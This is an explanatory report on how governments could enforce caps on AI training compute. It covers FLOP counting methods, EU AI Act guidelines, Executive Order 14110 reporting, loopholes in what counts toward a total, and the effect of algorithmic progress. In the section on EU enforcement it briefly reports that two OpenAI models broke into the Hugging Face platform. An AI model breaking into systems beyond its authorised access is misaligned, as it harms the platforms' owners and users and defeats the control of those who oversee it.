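# Domestic Enforcement of Training-Compute Caps through Reporting and Attestation

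## What a compute cap is and what an enforcer must find out

A training-compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer (the company or other body that trains a model) may use to train a single AI model. Some researchers have proposed caps to keep anyone from building the most dangerous systems. Limiting computation is appealing because training on this scale requires scarce chips in large buildings and leaves records, while nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will be. However, most of those records belong to the companies that the cap would restrain.

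### Training and its arithmetic

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers, called "weights", that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set the weights through training, which changes them a little at a time to improve a numerical score on some task (Aguirre 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it learns among other things to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A training run is the computation that produces the finished weights, though laws and proposals differ on which stages count towards its total compute.

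Each adjustment requires passing a batch of text through the network, measuring the error and working out how every weight should change. A large network has hundreds of billions of weights, and the text can run to trillions of words, so the work is far too much for one chip. The adjustments must also happen in sequence, because each starts from the weights the last one produced. Developers therefore split each adjustment across thousands of chips, which must exchange results before the next adjustment can begin. A group of chips connected closely enough to do this is called a computing cluster.

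Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A FLOP total is an amount of computation, while a chip's speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers abbreviate them similarly.

The worked examples below use the same round figures. The cap is 10^26 FLOP. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, in 16-bit arithmetic. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the work achieves, is 40%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. One chip then performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second and would need about 7,900 years, or roughly 69 million chip-hours, to reach the cap. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take 289 days, one of 30,000 chips about 96 days, and one of 100,000 chips 29 days.

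### A cap and a reporting threshold

A cap forbids training with more than a set amount of compute. A reporting threshold is an amount of compute above which training is still lawful, but the developer must tell the government about it. Some laws use a similar threshold to trigger safety duties.

The best-known compute rules all impose duties above a threshold without prohibiting larger training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train counts as a systemic risk unless shown otherwise, and its provider must assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on large training runs and large clusters. California's SB 53 imposes safety and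 transparency duties on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP.

They are therefore only partial evidence about enforcement. A developer that crosses a reporting threshold can easily comply by filing a report, and hiding the crossing would gain it only some secrecy and less paperwork. But a developer that crosses a cap has already broken the law and is unlikely to report it truthfully, so nearly every report the enforcer receives will show a number below the cap, whether or not that number is true. Experience with Executive Order 14110 suggests that an agency can run a reporting scheme, but it offers little evidence of how reliable the figures would be when a developer has a strong reason to falsify them. Ansari similarly concludes that reporting by cloud companies under the order is feasible to operate but untested against an adversary, and adds that the EU, the United States and the United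 Kingdom have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

A cap also needs a reporting threshold below it. If the duty to report began only at the cap, the enforcer would receive no reports. If it began at a tenth of the cap, the enforcer would at least have a list of the developers who could come near the limit, and could watch their totals climb. Timing also matters more under a cap than under a reporting requirement alone. A late report on a lawful run leaves the government without information for a while, but by the time an enforcer discovers an unlawful run late, the model already exists and people can copy it.

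### Proposals for a cap

Aguirre argues for an outright prohibition, with hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, backed by legal requirements on developers and security features inside the chips. Standard measurement and reporting of compute would come first. *Keep the Future Human* calls for "hard limits, and as unambiguous as possible", because restricting what complex and unpredictable software can do looks nearly impossible, whereas restricting the computation behind it is much easier. Aguirre wants the limits to apply worldwide, but he thinks governments can start on oversight now and leave the international agreements for later.

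*Keep the Future Human* defines training compute broadly. The definition includes data preparation, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and any other computation on which the network depends. If an older model wrote some of the training text, the computation behind that text can count too. This breadth closes obvious loopholes, but it also makes the enforcer's job harder because the relevant records may be spread across several companies and years.

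Ramiah and colleagues propose building the cap into the hardware. Their "Global Compute Pause Button", as Ansari describes it, combines chip registries and offline licences with tamper-proof limits that halt a chip after a set number of operations. Such a device could stop a run without a court order. But on-chip mechanisms like this still lack working prototypes, and a count of one chip's operations does not by itself show which training run they belonged to. A government that wanted a cap soon would have to rely on law, records and inspections.

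### Why 10^26, and how many models exceed it

The figure of 10^26 comes from the rules, not from any finding that danger begins there. Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 used it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the United States' AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules, also used it to define "controlled models".

Few models are known to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A list of large models kept by the research group Epoch AI, in a version from around mid-2025, has 33 that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Only two of its numerical estimates are above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch marks the Claude estimate as speculative, with a probable range that extends below 10^26. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. In a July 2026 copy of Epoch's data pages, the largest known training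 run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. The total number of models above 10^26 is available only as a projection. In May 2025, Epoch expected about 10 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He added that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute. His statement appears in a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead.

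In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for any scheme that depends on monitoring compute, because dangerous training may soon fit into clusters too small to monitor. The total apparently includes reinforcement learning, which strengthens the point. A reply in the same thread pointed out that "most" may not include Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, which could have used more.

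This is mainly an objection to the level of the cap, but the level also affects enforcement. A run at 10^25 FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips can supply in 29 days. Many more organisations can get 10,000 chips for a month than for most of a year, and the enforcer would have to monitor all of them.

### Four facts and who holds them

To catch a breach, or to be reasonably sure that none has happened, an enforcer must find out who has the chips, what ran on them, how many operations each run used, and whether anything was left out.

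Ownership of the chips is probably the easiest of these to establish. Chip sellers know their buyers, and only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through this supply chain over hunting for secret data centres. Outsiders can find out some of this too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use, adding to the group's earlier data on chip sales and owners. But a seller's records become outdated once the buyer resells or moves the chips. And if the buyer is a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, usually as a cloud service, the seller may not know who eventually uses the chips.

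The compute provider is better placed to know what ran. According to Ansari, providers already record for commercial purposes which chips a customer had, for how many hours, how the chips were networked, and how much power and bandwidth they used. These records could show that a customer held 20,000 closely connected chips for three months. They would not include the customer's code, and they cover only the provider's own services, so if a customer splits the work evenly between two providers, each records only half of it. When a developer trains in its own data centre, there is no separate provider, and the enforcer loses an independent source of evidence.

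Only the developer has a precise count of operations. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, point out that AI companies already have this number and could publish it, but the leading ones don't. Outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. If the estimate is 10^26, the true figure could then be anywhere between about 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^27, a range too wide for a prosecutor to use. Epoch AI's method of inferring compute from test scores is more accurate, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 on models whose true figure is known. That would still leave many runs near the cap undecided, and Epoch does not apply the method to "reasoning" models such as o1, where extra computation at the time of answering distorts the scores.

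The hardest fact to establish is whether a chip owner left any workloads out of its declaration, because no outside party has a complete record. The enforcer has to rely on compute accounting, which means subtracting the declared workloads from the total capacity of the owner's chips and checking whether the remainder is large enough to hide a forbidden run. Electricity utilities can help, since their meters show how much power a site drew regardless of what its owner declared, although heavy use could also come from climate simulation or financial modelling. Employees can help more, because they may know of an undeclared project. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims.

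### Attestation by people and by chips

"Attestation" has two meanings in this field. A signed attestation is a statement by a responsible company officer that a report is true, which carries legal liability if the report is false. Hardware attestation is a cryptographically signed record that a chip or other device makes of its own identity, state or workload. The device signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from that device and that nobody has altered it.

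A company officer can sign a statement about anything the officer can know, including that the company trained nothing else. This needs no new technology, but the statement's reliability depends on the officer's honesty, the quality of the information staff passed up, and the odds of getting caught. Hardware attestation depends much less on honesty, but it covers only chips that have the mechanism and provides no information about chips the enforcer doesn't know exist. It also fails if someone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem for location attestation, in which a chip's response times to servers around the world show roughly where it is. Someone with a stolen key could send the response from a different location.

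The most useful record for enforcing a cap would be a signed count of operations, but this is not yet available. The H100 already has FLOP counters, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined cheat because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

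### What a state can do at home

Much of the writing on verification assumes that the cheater is a foreign government. Scher and Thiergart consider a well-resourced state. Inspectors could visit its data centres only under an agreement. They think many of their mechanisms would also suit domestic regulation, and they list the domestic case, where adversaries are less capable, as future work.

A government has powers over a company on its own territory that no treaty inspector has. It can issue a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or to testify, and a court can punish refusal. Its officers can enter a data centre with a search warrant and copy the logs without the owner's consent. It can prosecute individuals as well as companies, which gives an engineer a personal reason not to falsify records and, later, to cooperate with investigators. It can also require a licence for any large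 cluster, on condition that the operator keeps records and allows regular inspections.

Licensing may matter most for runs that nobody declared. A judge will generally want evidence of a probable offence before signing a warrant, and a regulator who has never heard of a run has none. Inspection under a licence doesn't require any suspicion. It also gives the regulator physical access to data centres, which Scher and Thiergart stress can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready. Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident, because making it impossible is too high a standard. This suits domestic enforcement well, since a broken seal on a licensed machine might be enough to get a warrant even though it proves nothing about training.

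All of these powers are weaker outside the regulator's own country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. An American cap would therefore apply where most of the chips are. A developer in a country with few chips could rent capacity abroad, and its regulator would need a foreign government's help to see the provider's records.

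## Counting the compute in a training run

No instrument measures a training run's total compute directly, so a developer calculates it, either from the size of the model and the amount of training text or from the number of chips and how long they ran. The European Commission accepts both methods in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, but they are detailed enough to show where developers and an enforcer could disagree about a cap.

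### Counting from the model

For a large language model, the usual approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), and D is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments that make up the text).

The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. As a token passes forward through the network, the network multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations. Training then runs backward through the network to work out how to correct it. For each weight, this backward pass calculates how the error depends on the weight and on the number it was multiplied by. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the two passes together take six.

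For a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and 4 × 10^13 training tokens, six times the product of the two numbers is 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 4% below a cap of 10^26.

The formula assumes that a model uses all its weights on every token. But many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their blocks of weights. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses on a given token. If the example model had 4 × 10^12 parameters in total and used a tenth of them on each token, setting P to the total would give 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the correct figure.

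Long documents cause a different error. Language models compare each token with the tokens before it, and this work grows with the length of the text but involves no extra weights. In a standard design, it adds a fraction of about n/(12d) to the total, where n is the number of tokens the model reads at once and d is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of 16,000 and texts of 8,000 tokens, the addition is about 4%, just enough to bring the example run up to the cap. With texts of 128,000 tokens, it is 67%. The test in the Commission's guidelines for when developers can ignore this term compares the text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which looks like a mistake because practically every language model would pass.

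### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. The example run would take 50,000 chips about 4.8 million seconds, or 56 days, at a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. Multiplying N, L, H and U gives 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP again.

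A small change in the assumed utilisation puts the same run on the other side of the cap:

| Assumed utilisation | Total for 50,000 chips over 56 days | Compared with a cap of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8.4 × 10^25 | 16% below |
| 40% | 9.6 × 10^25 | 4% below |
| 42% | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1% above |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 20% above |

The Commission's own worked examples assume 50%. An enforcer who copied that assumption would accuse this developer of a breach that never happened.

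Utilisation is also the hardest of the four quantities to check. The enforcer can confirm the number of chips and the running time from purchase records and cloud logs, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but utilisation usually comes from the developer. Developers commonly calculate it by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6P and dividing by the peak speed. A hardware count that uses this figure repeats the model count, so the two will agree even if the token count is false. To check independently, the enforcer would need another source for utilisation, such as the chips' own counters or a test of the same code on a few of the same chips.

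The two methods can also give different totals when everyone is honest. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing everything raises the count from six operations per weight per token to eight, which would bring the example run to 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, but a counter inside the chip would include it, so regulators relying on both kinds of evidence would need to specify which total the cap limits.

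The peak speed in the formula also has to match the numerical precision of the run, because the guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the example cluster would perform 1.92 × 10^26 FLOP in 56 days, and someone who used the 16-bit peak by mistake would report half that. A rule could count an 8-bit operation as half an operation, but developers could then fit twice as many of them under the cap.

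In *Training compute thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss the same two methods and the difficulty of applying them to complex designs. They see a need for standardised methods. A cap increases that need, because developers would plan runs close to the limit, where small differences in method determine whether a run is legal.

### What belongs in the total

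The AI Act counts the compute used in activities meant to improve a model before release, and gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The Commission generalizes this, saying that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This test clearly excludes safety evaluations and research experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned, but other cases are harder to decide.

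In **reinforcement learning**, the model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task. A grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. If the developer of the example model uses 10% more compute on this stage, the total rises to about 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model over the cap.

Whether the total stays over the threshold depends on which operations count. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per weight, while training on it takes six. If the developer trains on one rollout in ten and discards the rest, most of the compute goes into generation. Counting only the operations that update the weights would bring the total down to 9.8 × 10^25. The guidelines do not mention rollouts, although their general test and their treatment of synthetic data both suggest counting all of them. They exclude the compute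 used to train a separate reward model, which some developers use as the grader.

A cap that left out reinforcement learning would miss much of what makes recent models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later o3. After pretraining, the two were about equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

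**Failed and restarted runs.** Large runs often crash. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, so after a crash they can load the latest copy and repeat the lost steps. The chip logs include the lost steps, but a count of the tokens used to train the finished weights does not. The guidelines don't discuss crashes, but their general test suggests leaving the lost steps out, since nothing from them survives in the model.

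Abandoned runs are harder for an enforcer to count. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 FLOP on one run, abandons it, and spends the same amount on another. If the second run starts from scratch, both models are under the cap. If it starts from the old weights, the guidelines count both runs, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster's usage records could look the same in either case. The rules for a cap would therefore need to require developers to keep saved weights and training logs from abandoned runs, or else count those runs unless the developer can show that nothing was reused.

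**Fine-tuning.** *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. The AI Act counts it, and California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning too. Models modified by another company are a harder case. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. This spares thousands of small users from paperwork. But if a cap used the same test, a second company could add 3 × 10^25 FLOP to the example model without triggering it, bringing the total to 1.26 × 10^26.

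**Synthetic data and distillation.** Developers often train on text that another model wrote. The guidelines count the compute used to generate that text, including text the developer discarded. If a model produces 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. The exemption is reasonable for text found on the web, but it would weaken a cap if a developer could exempt its own data by publishing it.

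In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher. This makes sense for a reporting duty, since the teacher should have its own report, but under a cap it lets a developer pass on abilities that took far more compute than the new model's total shows. The broader definition that Aguirre prefers can count the teacher's compute as well, but the total then grows with each generation. If a small model took 10^25 FLOP to train and the example model was its teacher, its total would be 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, making it illegal even though its teacher was legal. A workable rule might count only a share of the teacher's compute, though any particular share would be somewhat arbitrary.

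**Merged models.** Developers can combine the weights of several trained models, for instance by averaging them. Under the guidelines, the merged model's compute is the sum of the compute used to train all of them. Averaging two legal models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would therefore produce an illegal model with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Merging takes almost no compute, so an enforcer that looked only for large jobs would miss it. The evidence would be in the company's records of where the weights came from.

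### The European Union's threshold and its margin of error

A provider can contest the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough. A cap based on compute alone would allow neither exception.

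The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. Large runs need planning and reserved chips, so the Commission expects providers to estimate total compute before pretraining begins and to give notice then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is below it, they should keep monitoring the total during and after training. The notice must give the number of FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it.

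An enforcer could use the same procedure at a reporting threshold below the cap, but two weeks is too long to wait once a run reaches the cap. The example cluster performs about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, so a run that crossed a cap of 10^26 FLOP could be at 1.24 × 10^26 by the time the enforcer heard of it. Two significant figures are also too coarse, because a total of 1.04 × 10^26 would round down to the cap.

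The permitted error is larger still. Providers can use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. A provider whose true total was 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP could therefore report as little as about 8.1 × 10^25. To be sure that a model was under the cap, the enforcer would need a reported figure no higher than 7.7 × 10^25.

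The 30% margin does little harm for the EU's purposes. A provider near the 10^25 threshold might escape some safety duties for a while, but the largest models are so far above it that a 30% error makes no difference. A cap needs more accuracy. The Commission says the margin is there partly because compute is hard to estimate before training is complete, so a cap could allow 30% in the forecast and require a much more accurate count at the end, when the developer knows how many tokens it used.

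### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before the powers began.

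The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

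These powers are better suited to checking what a model can do than how much compute went into training it. Evaluating a finished model does not reveal its training compute, so to check a reported figure the Commission would have to demand the calculation and the records behind it. The Commission also still relies on companies for much of what it learns. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. An understated FLOP count would be harder to detect than a break-in because it has no victim who might notice it.

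### Error, interpretation and false reporting

Suppose the developer of the example model has used a total of 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of reinforcement learning but reports 9.8 × 10^25. The reported number alone does not show why it is wrong.

A figure of 9.8 × 10^25 could be an honest error by an engineer who used the hardware method and took utilisation to be 37% instead of 40%. It could be a favourable interpretation, since leaving out the compute used to generate rollouts gives the same figure. Or someone could have removed four days of chip time from the calculation, knowing that the chips were working on this model.

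The best way to tell these apart is to require developers to report their working as well as the total: active parameters, tokens at each stage, chip-hours, the source of the utilisation figure and a list of everything left out. The engineer's mistake would then show up as a mismatch between the two methods. Over time, honest errors should also overstate the total in some cases and understate it in others, so a developer whose errors always lower it deserves closer scrutiny.

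When a developer interprets the counting rule in its own favour, this is an honest dispute about the rule only if the report discloses the choice. The enforcer can then disagree and order a recount. A developer that leaves out rollouts and describes the result as the complete total has made a false report, even if a reasonable lawyer could have defended the exclusion. It is better still for the enforcer to publish a fixed method and answer questions before training begins, which leaves less room for convenient interpretations.

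Deliberate falsehood is the hardest kind of misreporting to prove from the report itself, because a careful liar will make the parameters, tokens and chip-hours agree. Evidence against the report has to come from records the filer did not control, such as a cloud provider's bills, or from someone who worked on the run.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even if compute is counted perfectly, the cap may become less effective as training methods improve, because a run just under 10^26 FLOP can eventually match an older run well above it. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that this is already happening.

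Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the effect. They trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined reduction was a factor of about 44 in six years, or a little under two per year. At that rate, a score that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach now would take 10^26 in less than four years.

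This is a rough guide at best. The largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the cap. Patel and Han think that better data may matter less for large models, and they did not study reinforcement learning. They also argue that better model designs were valuable mainly because they made larger runs possible. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that many innovations give little or no benefit in small runs, and that the benefit grows with training compute. Small experiments would then understate the gains near the cap. But this also strengthens the case for a cap, which would keep developers from the scale at which some new methods help most.

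Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. The data covered 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast.

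That does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. A cap would stop that part of the progress. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and extra compute almost at once. If so, part of the jump was catching up and will not repeat. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that two broader capability measures show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

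Pretraining loss also misses other kinds of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. Counting reinforcement learning toward a cap would limit the compute for this work, but not improvements in methods.

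A fixed cap would still slow AI progress even as algorithms improve. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. A cap removes that growth and leaves the gains from better methods. If Patel and Han's rate held at large scale, the effective compute of developers at the cap would grow by a factor of about two each year instead of nearly eight. The slowdown would be smaller if AI systems sped up the search for better methods.

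Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, which would take better pretraining methods into account. But such a limit has its own measurement problems. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per token look lower. And as Kaplan stresses, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. To measure loss, an enforcer would also need access to the model and a test text that the developer has not trained on, whereas compute leaves traces outside the company.

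### Lowering the cap

The usual reply to the objection is that the government can lower the cap as methods improve. Existing proposals already differ widely on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which give figures. Aguirre's and Miotti's proposals would each ban training above 10^27 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues' above 10^25, and Scher's above 10^24.

If the cap is ten times lower, a developer needs only a tenth as many chips to exceed it in the same time. At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, about 960 of the example chips would reach the limit in a month. The number of organisations with enough chips grows as the cap falls, though nobody has published a reliable count at each level. Epoch AI's list of large models gives a partial indication, with far more entries above 10^25 FLOP than above 10^26.

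The reporting threshold has to fall as well, and that may bring in more new parties than the cap does. Scher's proposal would regulate training from 10^22 FLOP and clusters from the equivalent of 16 H100s, which can reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. The Commission's consultation draft suggested the same 10^22 FLOP threshold for deciding which models count as general-purpose, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records. The final guidelines raised it to 10^23 because the Commission's examples below that figure were research models from non-commercial groups, such as universities and research non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. An enforcer with a low cap would have to watch many such groups, most of which would have no compliance department and would not want to break the law.

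A lower cap also makes it easier for a large owner to hide a forbidden run among its ordinary work. A cluster of 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so a 1% error in a month of whole-fleet accounting would be enough to hide the run.

Lowering the cap would also affect existing models. If it fell to 10^25 FLOP, the example model would already be almost ten times over it, and a cumulative count would forbid any further training, even a small update to fix a safety problem. Scher's proposal has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for training after the main run. A limit of that kind could allow such updates, but the enforcer would have to count two totals for each model, and 16 H100s could reach the smaller limit in only about six months.

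## Reporting training runs and clusters to the federal government

Executive Order 14110 created separate duties to report very large training runs and very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a rule to require these reports quarterly. The rule never took effect, but its text shows how a federal reporting duty could work and what that duty would miss if the government used it to enforce a cap.

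### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers that were building, or showed an intent to build, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that was good, or could easily become good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Reports had to cover current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

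A company cannot be sure before training what a model will be good at, so the order based its reporting thresholds on the number of operations used in training. The thresholds, which were to apply until the Secretary chose others, were 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained AI on it. A cluster counted if its theoretical maximum speed for AI training was 10^20 FLOP per second, all its machines were in one data centre, and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines. Separate provisions dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies.

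The order required companies to report the computing power of each cluster, but it did not explicitly require developers to report a training run's total compute. To enforce a cap, the government would need that total for every run close to the cap.

### Why the order covered both runs and clusters

With the example chips from earlier sections, a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second takes 100,000 chips. Smaller clusters can reach 10^26 FLOP too, but they need longer:

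| Chips in the cluster | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Cluster report due under the order? | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | Yes | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 5 × 10^19 | No | 58 days |
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | No | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | No | 289 days |

Without the duty to report training runs, the government would have collected only cluster reports, and a developer with 50,000 chips could have trained a model above the threshold in two months without telling anyone.

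But a run report depends on the developer admitting to the run. A cluster of 100,000 chips is much harder to hide, since chip sellers, builders and the electricity company all know about it. Once the government has the cluster's location and speed, it can also calculate the most computation the cluster could have performed. Over a 91-day quarter, 100,000 chips could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the owner reports no large run for that quarter, officials at least know whom to ask how the chips were used. Cluster reports also cover compute providers that train nothing themselves and would never file a run report.

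The cluster threshold was too high to enforce a cap. A threshold that covered every cluster able to perform 10^26 FLOP within six months would have to be about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 16,000 chips.

The order also did not specify the numerical precision. In 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 H100s can reach 10^20 operations per second, so the owner of the 50,000-chip cluster could have argued either way about whether it had to report.

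The cluster reports would have done almost nothing to help the government find training runs for biological models. A hundred of the example chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in 29 days, and a cluster of that size is a thousandth of the reporting threshold. The government would have had to rely on university groups and small companies to report their own training runs.

### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

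The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, kept the main thresholds but changed some of the conditions:

| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
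| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of machines | One data centre | No condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly, looking six months ahead |

The higher network speed would have excluded some clusters, though probably few that mattered. H100 clusters commonly use 400 Gbit/s links. Many clusters of Nvidia's previous generation of chips used 200 Gbit/s links, but those chips are about a third as fast as H100s, so a cluster would need over 300,000 of them to reach the computing-speed threshold.

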